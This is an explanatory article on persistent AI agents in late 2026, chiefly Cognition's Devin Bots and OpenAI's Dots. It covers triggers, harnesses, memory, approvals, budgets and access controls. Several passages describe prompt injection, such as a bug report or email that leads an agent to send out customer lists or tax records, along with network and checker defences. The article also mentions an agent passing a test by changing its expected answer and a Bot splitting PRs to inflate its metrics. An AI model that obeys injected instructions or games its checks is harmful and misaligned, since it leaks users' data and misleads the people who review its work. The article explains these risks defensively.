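# Devin Bots, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet: persistent AI agents in late 2026

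## What a persistent agent is and how three companies came to sell one

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps its memory and its assignment between conversations and can start work without a new request from its user. Three companies each launched one between September and November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released Dots. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Duet. Cognition, a San Francisco startup known for the programming agent Devin, released Devin Bots. Dots and Duet are general assistants that can also do programming through their makers' coding products, Codex and Claude Code respectively. Devin Bots do only software work. *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026) described the product as a manager for teams of Devin agents on projects that run for days or weeks.

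These companies use "agent" to mean a model that acts as well as answers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines it as a model that directs its own steps and use of tools, whereas an ordinary program follows a fixed script. The agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this loop until the task is done or it needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent works through a stack of receipts from a business trip, reading each photo, picking out the vendor and the amount, and filing the expense. If the company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. A fixed script would fail unless its programmer had foreseen the cap.

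### What the person does

Programmers have so far worked with AI models in four ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what is left for the person to do.

With code completion, a person writes the program and the model suggests the next few words or lines, which the person accepts or ignores right away. Shao recalls that GitHub Copilot began this way.

A chatbot answers questions but leaves the rest of the work to the person, such as copying code out of the answer, running it, and pasting the error message back into the chat. In ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), the Associated Press explained that a chatbot can help someone draft an email, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

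A person gives a coding agent one task, leaves, and comes back to judge the result. Devin was an early product of this kind. Scott Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Cognition had equipped it with a code editor, a browser and a shell (a window for typed commands), all inside a sealed-off computing environment. In one of Wu's examples, somebody gives Devin a link to a bug report, and Devin sets up the project, gathers the context and does the work, then stops until somebody asks for something else.

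A person gives a persistent agent a responsibility that may have no end. Shao gives the example of a company that tells a Bot to build an Android version of its iPhone app. The Bot divides up the work, assigns it to Devin agents, and then keeps the Android app up to date as the iPhone version changes. This upkeep is closer to a job than a task. The person sets the goal and limits in advance and answers questions as they come up. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, described the same arrangement for Dots.

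The four overlap. An engineer might use all of them in one afternoon, and much of a persistent agent's work on a software project is what an ordinary coding agent would do, except that something other than a person starts it.

### The parts, followed through one night's work

According to Anthropic, an agent has four components: a model, a harness, tools, and an environment to run in. A persistent agent also needs memory that outlasts the conversation and a trigger to start it running. A small, made-up job shows what each part does.

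Suppose an online shop has a program that calculates prices and a test for it, which is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the right answer. This test checks that a 10 percent discount on a $50 order gives $45. The shop runs all its tests every night, and at 2 a.m. this one fails because the program returned $50.

Everyone is asleep, so the agent needs a trigger, which can be a scheduled time or an event. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) describes Automations, which start Devin when something happens in Slack (a workplace chat service), GitHub (where many companies store their code) or Linear (a task tracker), without anyone opening a chat. In the shop's case, the event is a notice from GitHub that a test has failed.

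The agent starts up on a cloud computer, a remote virtual machine that keeps running when everyone's laptop is closed. It copies the shop's code there and reruns the test to confirm that the failure is real. Using a separate machine is also a security measure. Scott Wu told Shao that Cognition's setup keeps Bots away from the passwords and keys on engineers' own laptops.

The model does the reasoning. It reads the error message, guesses that one of yesterday's changes dropped the discount, and picks the files to open. The model can only produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the commands it writes, feeds the output back, and keeps the loop going. The harness also supplies the shop's standing instructions.

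A language model does not by itself carry information from one conversation to the next, so the harness has to store notes and load them again. The shop's notes might record that the team likes small changes, or that a different test fails on the first of every month for a harmless reason. Cognition added a memory feature to Devin on October 5, 2026, along with "dreaming", a daily background process that improves the index of what Devin has stored about a user.

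To see yesterday's changes and leave a message for the team, the agent needs connections to the shop's other software. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Each connection makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker more ways to attack it. Agent makers worry most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, a web page or a bug report, hoping the agent will follow them.

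Approval rules determine what the agent may do alone. The shop might let it read all the code and propose a repair, but require a person's consent before the repair reaches customers. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so Claude can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. Asking for approval more often does not always make an agent safer. Anthropic has found that people sometimes stop paying attention when a task brings dozens of requests. Requests can also delay work at night, since a question asked at 2:10 may go unanswered until nine.

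By half past two, the agent has found the cause, changed two lines, rerun the tests and left the proposed change for an engineer to read in the morning.

Real companies already do something close to this. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cognition product that investigates alerts from live software. At Reducto, a Cognition customer, Devin is the first to respond to most engineering alerts. When a problem is of medium severity, Devin often either fixes it or prepares and tests a repair before paging an engineer. These steps match those of the invented shop, though this is a vendor's account of its own customer.

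### Pull requests, tests and code review

The proposal that the agent left overnight is called a pull request, and most statistics on AI and programming count pull requests in some form.

A company keeps its code in a shared store called a repository. Engineers normally edit a copy of the code and then open a pull request, or PR, which is a page showing which lines they want to add or remove, and why. The company's tests usually run on the PR automatically. In code review, a colleague reads the PR and approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. If the team accepts the PR, somebody merges it into the shared code. The team often releases the new version to customers later, as a separate step, and can revert a merged change if it causes trouble.

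Tests and review catch different mistakes. The agent in the shop could have made the failing test pass by changing the expected answer from $45 to $50. Every test would then pass, but every customer with a discount code would pay too much. Or $50 might have been the right price, because the shop ended the discount yesterday and nobody updated the test. A reviewer who knows the business can tell whether the discount still applies, which no test can determine.

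Vendors tend to describe their agents as handing work over to a person once a pull request (PR) is ready to merge. Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* advertises an agent that "won't stop until the PR is ready to merge", which leaves the merging to somebody else. Cognition was similarly cautious with a tool it published in October 2026 for repairing serious security flaws in PHP and Node.js, two widely used pieces of web software. The tool asks before it changes anything, tests before and after, and opens one PR for each affected repository.

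PR counts measure how many changes were proposed or accepted, but not their size, which can range from one line to several thousand, or their value to customers. Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, said in June 2026 that an internal deployment of Claude reviews and merges 65% of the code changes from the company's product team, Quartz reported. That figure doesn't show who wrote the code, but it does mean that a merged PR there is no longer evidence that a person has read it.

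### From Devin to Dots

Most of the parts of an always-on agent were on sale before anyone combined them under that name. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company released Cowork, an agent for office work that ran on the user's own Mac, in January 2026. It added scheduled tasks on February 25 and, on March 17, a persistent thread through which people could manage the agent from a phone. From July 7, the agent could keep working in the cloud with the laptop closed. Duet followed in October. Cognition had already let Devin schedule its own recurring sessions, each continuing from the last, and split large tasks among several Devins on separate virtual machines.

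Better models, as well as packaging, are probably part of the explanation. They arrived over the same months, and an agent that works all night unsupervised has to be right more often than one whose user can step in.

The main dates are these.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2024 | Cognition introduces Devin | Wu |
| June 23, 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Tag, an agent inside Slack | Anthropic |
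| July 23, 2026 | Cognition welcomes the Interaction Company, its new acquisition and the maker of the AI assistant Poke | Cognition |
| September 8, 2026 | Meta launches Muse in the United States | ABC News |
| September 29, 2026 | OpenAI launches Dots for its Pro, Business and Enterprise customers | Fried |
| October 21, 2026 | Anthropic opens a research preview of Duet to Pro and Max subscribers | Anthropic |
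| November 17, 2026 | Cognition launches Devin Bots | Shao |

Claude Tag is the closest workplace forerunner. Anyone in a Slack channel can type @Claude and give it a task, and the whole channel shares one Claude, so a colleague can see what it is doing and take over. According to Quartz, it builds a memory of the team's work from the channel's conversations. In its "ambient" mode it also acts without being asked, for example by returning to a stalled discussion. Administrators decide which tools, data and channels each instance can reach, so that what it learns in the legal department isn't available in engineering. Cat Wu conceded that many of the capabilities had existed before, and said the appeal was being able to tag it like a coworker. Devin Bots later took a similar approach, in which a Bot joins a team's Slack as a separate member and several colleagues can work with it. Devin Bots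 also uses technology from the Interaction Company.

Muse brought the idea to the general public. Meta offered it to American adults for schedules, shopping and longer projects such as a year's exercise plan. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that has a dedicated computer with its own browser, works across a person's everyday apps and learns from their conversations. The shop's night-time agent has the same features, but Muse handles holidays and errands instead of code. Muse topped the download charts in its early days, and Fried said it had "moved markets".

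Most reporters therefore had Muse in mind when the next two products arrived. Capelouto's *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) mention the rivalry in their headlines, as do Fried's and Keverenge's articles. Bonifacic's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* (2026) followed three weeks later.

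Fortune grouped Dots and Duet with Devin Bots in its report on the Bots launch. In October, the same reporter had grouped Duet with Meta's and OpenAI's personal assistants in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026). Both groupings are reasonable, but they suit different buyers. Somebody who wants help with email and travel will compare Dots and Duet with Muse, and has no use for a Devin Bot. A software team has reason to compare Dots and Duet with Devin Bots, because Dots and Duet can pass programming work to Codex and Claude Code. Cognition competes from an awkward position, since Devin runs partly on models from outside labs, and Shao describes the model companies as both its suppliers and its competitors.

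## Devin Bots: a manager for teams of coding agents

A Devin Bot turns a goal into tasks, starts a Devin coding agent for each one, checks the results and brings some decisions to a person. It does not write code itself. Ten days after the launch, 芳賀 (Haga, 2026) described using a Devin Bot as a customer in *Devin Bot に毎朝のパフォーマンス改善を任せてみた* ("I put a Devin Bot in charge of performance improvements every morning"). Haga is an engineer at kickflow, a Japanese company whose software routes employees' requests to the managers who approve them.

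Cognition had already built much of the ability to manage agents eight months earlier. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) describes a main Devin session that coordinates others. It works out what a large job involves, divides it among "managed Devins", follows their progress and combines the results. That coordinator handled one job at a time, whereas a Bot has an ongoing job.

### Building the Android app and keeping it current

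Cognition's example of such a job is building an Android version of an iPhone app. Suppose a chain of gyms has an iPhone app for booking classes and wants the same app on Android.

Someone at the company opens the Bots page in Devin's web app, picks a template for the kind of work, and answers the Bot's question about its goal, which can take just one sentence. At kickflow, the Bot then chose a code repository and its sources of information, and asked Haga to correct any wrong choice. The gym's Bot would need read access to the iPhone code and a place to put the Android code.

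Next, the Bot divides up the work. Programmers usually write iPhone apps in one language, Swift, and Android apps in another, Kotlin, so the agents have to rewrite most of the app. The Bot could give the login screen to one Devin, the class timetable to another and payments to a third. But all of them need the code that connects to the gym's servers, and if they start at the same moment, each may write its own version. A sensible manager would have one agent finish the shared code first.

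According to Cognition's documentation, the coordinating Devin can give each assignment a prompt, a usage limit and a "playbook", which is a reusable set of detailed instructions. If the job has a fixed structure, with some stages building on the results of others, the user can ask Devin to coordinate it with a script. The script records what happened and can resume after an interruption. The documentation covers Devin in general, but Bots start their agents in much the same way.

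Each managed Devin has its own virtual machine, so a problem on the payments agent's machine does not stop the agent working on login. Each agent tests its own changes before it reports back. If two agents edit the same file in incompatible ways, the coordinator resolves the conflict. People can also open any agent's session and message the agent directly.

Cognition's *Devin Docs* list an Android emulator, which imitates an Android phone, and Mac virtual machines with the equivalent for the iPhone. The agents could therefore run both versions of the gym app without physical phones and compare them screen by screen. Devin can also record a video of itself using what it built, and Wu told Shao that an engineer might ask a Bot for one. A gym manager who can't read Kotlin could watch the video and quickly see whether the booking button works. The video won't show whether the app stores customers'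 card details safely, so somebody still has to review the code.

Devin can split a large change into an ordered stack of smaller PRs, which are easier to read. Cognition also advertises an automatic review of every PR, including how the screens look, before a person sees it. The kickflow Bot added its own check before asking Haga for a review, and assigned the review team to the more complicated PRs. By that point, AI has checked AI's work two or three times. But if the Bot misunderstood the goal when it wrote the assignments, the code could match them and still be wrong.

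The gym might also have a separate quality assurance (QA) Bot test each new version, while a Developer Bot is in charge of the code. If the QA Bot found that cancelling a class on Android did not refund the customer, it would send the Developer Bot the steps to reproduce the fault. The Developer Bot would assign a Devin to repair it, and the QA Bot would repeat the steps on the repaired version. According to Cognition's release notes, sharing with a group can turn on messaging between the Bots in that group, which makes this handover possible. The QA Bot has the advantage that it did not plan the code it tests. But if the two Bots disagreed about what counts as a fault, they could send it back and forth at the gym's expense.

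Some questions need a business decision. The iPhone app takes Apple Pay, for example, so somebody has to decide whether the Android app should take Google Pay, which may require a new contract. A Bot collects these questions in its Inbox, along with reports on its work, and colleagues can also ask it whether anything is waiting for them. Work that does not depend on the answers can continue in the meantime.

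Once the Android app is finished, the Bot can use Devin's Automations to start work again when the iPhone app changes. According to Cognition, one automation can have several triggers and starts when any of them occurs. The gym's Bot could run whenever somebody merges a change to the iPhone app, and every morning in case it missed one. It would then have to work out which changes the Android app also needs, such as a new filter for evening classes, and which it can ignore, such as a fix for a crash that only happens on iPhones.

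Cognition (2026) wrote in *Cognition at $78B*, its December 3 funding announcement, that Bots are "already keeping Android apps at parity with iOS". The company did not name an app or say how long the Android versions take to catch up or how much of the work people have to correct. Without those details, it is hard to tell how closely real projects match the example.

### A Bot's first days at kickflow

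The kickflow Bot had a narrower job, which Haga describes in much more detail. It was to keep checking the company's code for places where the software was slow and open PRs to speed them up. Haga chose a template called Software Factory, which came with a workflow, and did the whole setup by chatting with the Bot. The setup took about 45 minutes, and the first PR arrived after about 25.

The Bot suggested a daily patrol, the engineer chose 6 a.m., and the Bot started the first one immediately. It found six possible improvements. Without asking anyone, it had its agents start on the four it was confident about. It sent the other two to the Inbox, each with a recommendation. One resembled a PR that the team had closed, and the other might have changed how the product's search behaved. The engineer told the Bot to follow its recommendations.

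The Bot starts each later patrol by reviewing its open PRs and unfinished agent sessions and recording what it has learned. It then has agents search the code and the data from Datadog and Sentry, two services that track the speed and errors of live software. It also checks which PRs the team has closed, so it does not propose a rejected idea again. It gives each good candidate to a separate agent until ten PRs are waiting for review.

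Haga gives measurements for five of the PRs. Most of them reduce the number of queries, which are requests a program sends to its database. A "ticket" here is an employee's request for approval.

| Part of the product | Measured effect of the PR |
|---|---|
| Copying a ticket | Removes all the queries that check for duplicates; other queries unchanged |
| Creating a ticket | About 43% fewer queries |
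| One list screen | About 94% fewer queries and a 64% shorter response time |
| Updating a ticket | About 73% fewer lookups of approvers |
| Fetching a ticket's details | About 97% fewer queries for form fields |

The team had not yet merged any of the five PRs, and the figures come from measurements made within them. Only the list screen has a figure for wait time, which is what customers notice. Removing 94% of its queries shortened the wait by 64%, so the other four PRs may also shorten waits by less than their query counts suggest.

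I would expect this kind of job to suit a Bot better than most.

The Bot can time a slow screen to check whether a change helped. No single number measures the quality of the gym's Android app, which depends more on taste.

The Bot also misunderstood Kickflow's merge rules. The repository automatically merges PRs that meet certain conditions, and the Bot turned one of its own PRs back into a draft because it assumed the same would happen to it. The team had excluded Devin's PRs from automatic merging, so the mistake only made the Bot more careful than necessary. The opposite mistake would have mattered more without that exclusion. Haga advises telling a Bot about such team-specific rules at the start.

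### Sharing a Bot with colleagues

People reach a Bot mostly through the messaging apps they already use. According to Cognition's Slack documentation, a Bot can have its own Slack app and handle, separate from @Devin. A team could therefore have one Bot for the Android app and another for slow database queries, each with its own handle. Colleagues can mention a Bot in a channel, message it privately, or text it over iMessage. Devin also has a voice mode, in which a user can talk through an idea on a call and then hand over the work.

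The Interaction Company's technology probably helps with this, since people use its assistant, Poke, by text message. A Bot has to answer people and also contact them when it is stuck or needs a decision, and a text may reach an engineer who has stopped work for the day.

An agent that can send messages at any time can become a nuisance. Cognition's *Devin's Slack Etiquette* reproduces the instructions Devin receives whenever it starts work in Slack, which are to stay silent by default because "a wrong or unnecessary reply costs more than any number of skipped messages". The instructions are for Devin generally, but unnecessary messages are likely to be a bigger problem with Bots, since a team may have several in the same channels.

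Everyone who uses a Bot shares the same one. Haga notes that a user can open any number of conversations with it, all sharing one memory. If a designer at the gym tells the Bot to ignore tablets for now, an engineer who asks about the tablet layout the next day should get an answer that reflects this. But the engineer may not know that the designer changed the plan.

Shared ownership caused some confusion at kickflow too. The Bot had set up the 6 a.m. patrol under its own name, so the patrol did not appear in the engineer's list of automations. Closing the conversation did not stop the patrol, because the automation wakes the Bot itself. Only archiving or deleting the Bot ends its work. Unless a user has linked a GitHub account, the PRs appear under Devin's name with no mention of which Bot asked for them. A company with a dozen Bots would want its own list of what each one does and who looks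 after it.

### Memory and "dreaming"

Devin's memory consists of notes on a user's preferences, corrections and lessons from past projects. Over time the notes pile up, and some go out of date or repeat each other. The daily "dreaming" process keeps them organized.

The version of memory that Cognition released in October was meant to help Devin learn how a particular user likes to work. A Bot has many users and one job, so it needs different notes. For the gym's Bot, knowing that the team postponed the tablet version until spring is more useful than knowing that one engineer likes short explanations. According to Cognition's release notes, the nightly refinement of a Bot's memory now follows rules written for Bots instead of the personal ones.

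At kickflow, the Bot's memory was useful from the start because the Bot recorded what it learned before each new patrol. It is harder to judge how well the memory works over a long project. Cognition told Shao that Bots remember context across weeks, but Haga wrote only ten days after the launch. Difficult cases tend to come later, such as when the team changes its mind about something the Bot noted two months earlier.

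### Choosing models and setting a budget

A Bot can use different AI models for different parts of a project. Wu told Shao that it picks suitable models for planning, design and operating a computer, and gives routine coding to faster, cheaper ones. Cognition trains some of these models itself, for software engineering and code review, and the rest come from other labs.

The savings can be large, because cheap models have become fairly good at programming. Cognition publishes scores on FrontierCode 1.1, its own test of AI-written code changes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, at a low effort setting, scored 58.1% at 21 cents per task. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 58.4%, beating the older Sonnet 5 while costing about an eighth as much. For the gym app, an expensive model could reasonably plan how the payments work while a cheap one writes the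 routine settings screens.

Cost matters more with a Bot than with an ordinary coding agent because a Bot can spend money without a person starting each task. It can start several agents every morning, each using paid computing time. Companies can therefore give each Bot its own budget and compare its spending with the results it delivers. They would have to choose how to measure those results carefully, because a Bot judged by its number of merged pull requests would look better if it split every change in two. Response times or customer complaints would be harder to manipulate.

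Cognition was already moving towards this kind of accounting before it launched Bots. On October 19 it introduced cost controls that allocate spending according to how efficiently engineers use Devin. It argued that a single cap for everyone holds back the most efficient engineers.

A Bot can use up reviewers' time as well as money. Kickflow's limit of ten PRs awaiting review protects that time. Without it, a Bot with a generous budget could open PRs faster than the team could review them. Haga had not yet decided how many PRs a single patrol should be allowed to open.

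### What a Bot can reach

Cognition keeps Bots off engineers' laptops and, Shao reports, also limits what the Bots can access. Administrators decide which repositories and tools each Bot can use. Network controls are meant to stop data from leaving without permission, even after a successful prompt injection.

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a bug report about the gym app, telling the agent to send the customer list to an outside website. Even if the agent obeys, the network controls will block the transfer as long as the administrator has allowed connections only to the gym's own services and a few others. The controls are weaker against leaks through a service the Bot is allowed to use, such as a comment on a public GitHub page.

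Devin had settings like these before Bots. An administrator could write a security profile that restricts access to the network, code repositories and connected tools, and apply it to an organization, an automation or a single session. According to Cognition, administrators can also limit which outside events may start an automation. For example, a company might not want a message in a busy Slack channel to start work on its payment system.

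Even when the Bot is kept off people's laptops, it may still need some passwords, because many jobs require a login. Cognition's documentation describes a store for passwords and keys that Devin can use to sign in to other services. Devin can also save a browser login so that later sessions start already signed in. If the gym's agents need to log in to the payment provider, giving them a test account would be much safer than giving them the real one.

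Instructions or access permissions can limit what a Bot does. Devin had access to several of kickflow's repositories, and Haga told the Bot in the chat to work only on the main one. A model may fail to follow an instruction like that, but it can't change the other repositories if an administrator removes its access to them. Removing access is the better method where a mistake would do serious harm.

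### Early customers and open questions

Before the launch, Cognition gave early access to dozens of customers, including Decagon, Fireworks AI and Reducto. The company told Shao that these customers' use of Bots grew tenfold in two weeks. This is hard to interpret without a starting figure, because a trial that begins with a few Bots can quickly grow tenfold. The three named customers are also young AI companies, which are probably more willing than a bank or a hospital to let an agent work on their software unattended.

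Cognition announced Bots in Japan at a business briefing on November 24, a week after the American launch. DeveloperZine's *Cognition、目標を受けて複数のDevinを指揮する「Devin Bots」を国内発表* (2026) reported that Japanese sales of enterprise licences for Devin as a whole had grown about ninefold in a year, and that Cognition expected to have more than 50 enterprise customers there by the end of 2026. At Cognition's Merge Tokyo event the same day, speakers from companies including Mizuho Securities and the internet company DeNA described how they use Devin, as DeveloperZine's *「チームの限界を決めるのは、技術ではなく目標の大きさ」* (2026) reported.

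By December 3, Cognition was calling Bots its "fastest-growing product yet", again without saying how many customers use them. Besides the Android apps, it gave two examples of their work. One is keeping "P99 latency" under 150 milliseconds, which means that 99 out of 100 requests to a piece of software are answered within that time. This resembles the kickflow job, and a customer could easily check it. The other example, turning every bug report into a finished repair, is a much bolder claim, because some bug reports are mistaken and others describe behavior the company intended. The announcement's figures for individual customers, such as Citigroup, are for Devin and not Bots in particular.

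At launch, Cognition had not disclosed a price for Bots or said whether they were generally available. Haga created kickflow's Bot from the ordinary web app after reading the announcement, which partly settles the question of availability. Devin's paid plans started at $20 a month in June, but a Bot that sends out several agents every morning could use far more computing than a person who assigns tasks by hand. Haga does not say what the kickflow Bot cost to run, and Cognition's December announcement gives no price.

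## Dots: OpenAI's general agent and its link to Codex

A Dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that serves one person and keeps working between conversations. It can program, but most of OpenAI's examples don't involve software. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a TV that goes on sale for $300 less a few weeks after the user buys it. Without having been asked to watch TV prices, the Dot notices the sale, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

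### How a Dot works

OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, describes a Dot as running on the GPT-6 Astra model and having its own Linux computer in the cloud. At first, the Dot can use only that computer. To reach a calendar, an inbox or a code repository, the Dot needs plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services. In *OpenAI's Dots*, a first look for the Apple-focused site MacStories, Voorhees found that the Dot asked for access to a tool when a task required it.

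According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a new Dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about its owner, then learns from feedback how they like to work. In one of the page's examples, a Dot turns an interview transcript into show notes and social media posts, and applies the owner's edits across the drafts. Dots probably store what they learn as notes, as Devin does.

When its owner isn't using it, a Dot reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats an example from the launch in which an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. The Dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved. A Dot can find such things only in connected apps, so with access to the calendar alone, it would probably have missed the forgotten invoice.

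People can message a Dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, or talk to it on a voice call, including through Apple CarPlay. OpenAI also advertised text messages at launch, but in December only eligible Pro subscribers could text a Dot from their phone's messaging app, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026), a Japanese news report.

*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one into a conversation. This would be convenient, but strangers could email prompt injections directly to a Dot unless OpenAI limits who may write to it.

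### From one model to several

GPT-6 Astra was not new when OpenAI launched Dots. Less than a day before the launch, OpenAI had delayed the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot.

Since November, OpenAI has routed a Dot's tasks to different models, all cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Tasks began to run on GPT-6.1 Terra. In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says give better results on demanding work while producing less text. A request to cancel a mailing list and a request to redesign a website may therefore go to different models, although the owner still talks to one Dot.

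OpenAI needed the savings. Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, had told Fortune a month earlier that Dots were "compute-heavy" and that offering them to the general public would require a breakthrough in efficiency. Dots use computing time for background research even on days when their owners ask for nothing.

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder tasks in LifeVal, its own test of everyday errands such as booking a class or ordering groceries. Over the same period, the cheapest personal subscription that includes a Dot fell from $100 to $20 a month. The saving looks large enough to explain the price cut, though a subscription also has to pay for the rest of ChatGPT.

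### What a Dot may do without asking

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give a Dot goals and define what it can do on its own. Some actions have fixed rules.

| Action | What the Dot needs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading connected apps in the background | No approval each time, but it has only read-only tools | Reynar |
| Using a new tool | Permission, which it requests when a task needs the tool | Voorhees |
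| Using the owner's Mac | Permission granted on that Mac, with the ChatGPT app open there | Voorhees |
| Signing in to a website | Approval, and a login saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's password manager | oaoage |
| Buying something through ChatGPT Wallet | Approval for every purchase | oaoage |

Under the read-only rule, a Dot doing background research can find the missing invoice but can't send it. The rule doesn't protect privacy, because the Dot still reads whatever is in the inbox.

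Users can set further preferences in advance through Custom Rules. For example, a user might let a Dot move meetings with colleagues freely but have it ask before emailing a client. A broad rule reduces interruptions, but it also covers cases the user didn't think of. The Dot could move a meeting with the chief executive, for instance, if the chief executive counts as a colleague.

OpenAI also runs a separate check before a Dot acts. This is sensible, because whatever led the Dot to a bad decision will probably also lead it to defend that decision. If a prompt injection on a web page has led a Dot to conclude that its owner wants tax records emailed to a stranger, asking the same Dot whether this is a good idea may not help. A check that has not gone through the same reasoning is more likely to stop the email, though it can also make mistakes.

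Owners can also review a Dot's work afterwards. Voorhees's Dot kept a list of recent activity, and by December OpenAI had added a screen where users can see what a Dot is watching and working on, check results, and delete tasks. The screen should be most useful for standing assignments, which are easy to forget. Someone who asked a Dot to look for apartments in October, for example, may have signed a lease by December. Owners can pause a Dot at any time.

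### What administrators control

At a company, the administrator sets the outer limits for Dots. According to OpenAI, administrators manage access, personal Dots, what Dots can do with computers, connected apps, and messaging.

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes two settings for apps in ChatGPT. App access determines who can use a connected app, and app permissions determine when ChatGPT asks before using it. For example, a company could give only its finance staff access to the accounting system and still have ChatGPT ask them before it changes an entry. Since Dots use the same plugins, these settings should apply to them too. Administrators can set access by role only on the Enterprise and Edu (school and university) plans. On the cheaper Business plan, they can only turn an app on or off for everyone.

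The default setting probably affects more companies than any of these details. Until November 18, employees on an Enterprise plan could use Dots only if an administrator had enabled them for their role. Since then, Dots have been on unless the administrator opts out. If the administrator changed nothing, a company would have had no Dots in October but could have had one for every employee by the end of November.

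Dots are not available to organizations that keep their ChatGPT data in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI tells healthcare customers to check first which features they can use under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

### Programming through Codex

OpenAI's help page suggests improving an app as one of the first projects for a Dot. The Dot can scope a change, write the code and test it, "so you have working changes to review". By this account, it works alone until the owner decides whether to accept the tested change.

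The link to Codex matters for larger jobs. Codex organizes work in threads, which are separate conversations with their own histories. Voorhees found that the best way to handle a growing project was to move it from the Dot's main conversation to a Codex thread and have the Dot manage it. This worked reliably the couple of times Voorhees tried it.

Suppose a bakery owner wants to take cake orders on the shop's website. The owner discusses it with a Dot, which identifies the need for an order form, a payment page and a daily limit on orders. The form and the payment page could each become a Codex thread, and the Dot would follow both and tell the owner when there is something to try. The Dot would then be managing a small team of coding agents, as a Devin Bot does. The owner can follow along by phone. Voorhees found it easier to reach a Dot from an iPhone than to use Codex's own remote feature.

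The Dot may also have information that a coding agent working only from the code would lack. It could have read in the bakery's email that customers keep asking for gluten-free cakes, so the form needs a box for that. OpenAI describes something similar in its own offices, where a bug appears in Slack "and dots immediately start investigating". The person who reported the bug doesn't have to open Codex or even know how to use it.

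Some programming requires more than a Linux computer. To build an iPhone app, for example, a Dot would also need access to a Mac, because Apple's tools for building them run on Macs. Voorhees could connect only one Mac at a time and had to authorize each from the machine itself. While working on a laptop in a coffee shop, Voorhees wanted the Dot to update a script on a Mac mini at home. This required logging in to the mini remotely, authorizing the Dot there, and switching back to the laptop. A connected Mac also exposes its files and apps to the Dot.

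Usage limits may also discourage people from giving a Dot large projects. At launch, OpenAI did not count a Dot's own work against the subscription. Work that starts in Codex or ChatGPT Work counts at the normal rate, oaoage reports. If this includes threads that a Dot opens, a Dot working overnight could use most of its owner's Codex allowance by morning.

### Specialist Dots and Microsoft Agent 365

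A personal Dot works for its owner, which can be a problem when the news matters to someone else. Reynar imagines a 40-person agency where a software vendor emails the office manager that the annual plan will renew on November 1 instead of December 1. The office manager's Dot may well notice the email, but it will notify the office manager. The operations lead, who had planned to cut seats before December 1, finds out only if the office manager passes it on.

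Reynar's company, this+that, sells a product meant to solve this problem, so the example is not surprising. But the same thing could easily happen with software if a customer reported a bug to a salesperson whose Dot isn't connected to the engineers' task tracker.

OpenAI is testing one possible solution, specialist Dots, with a few large customers. An organization gives each specialist Dot a defined responsibility and "its own identity, credentials, and access to the systems it needs." For example, a company could give its invoice Dot access to only the accounting system, whereas a personal Dot can use whatever its owner has connected. A specialist Dot's work also shouldn't end when a particular employee leaves.

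The pilots draw on OpenAI's internal tests in areas such as procurement, invoice processing and customer support. These examples don't include software development. A specialist Dot that looked after an app would resemble a Devin Bot, but OpenAI seems to have started with office work.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also announces a link between specialist Dots and Microsoft Agent 365, Microsoft's service for keeping track of a company's AI agents and what they can access. An IT department that already uses Agent 365 should be able to supervise the Dots alongside its other agents, though the link doesn't obviously make a Dot better at its job.

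Teams that don't have access to the pilots can use workspace agents, which OpenAI launched in April. These belong to a team, and somebody has to build each one for a particular workflow. One of OpenAI's examples monitors Slack, support channels and public forums for product feedback and turns it into prioritized tickets. It would catch the customer's bug report if the salesperson mentioned it in Slack, but not if the report stayed in the salesperson's inbox.

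### Two early tests

Voorhees set up a Dot at OpenAI's DevDay conference in late September, named it Puck, and used it more and more over the following days. The permission requests "felt natural" and did not become annoying.

The main complaint was that each user could have only one Dot. Everything went into a single conversation, which grew long by the end of a working day. ChatGPT's search did not cover it, so Voorhees had to scroll back to find something from that morning. Moving documents into Spaces, a ChatGPT feature for shared documents, helped somewhat, but Spaces was buggy.

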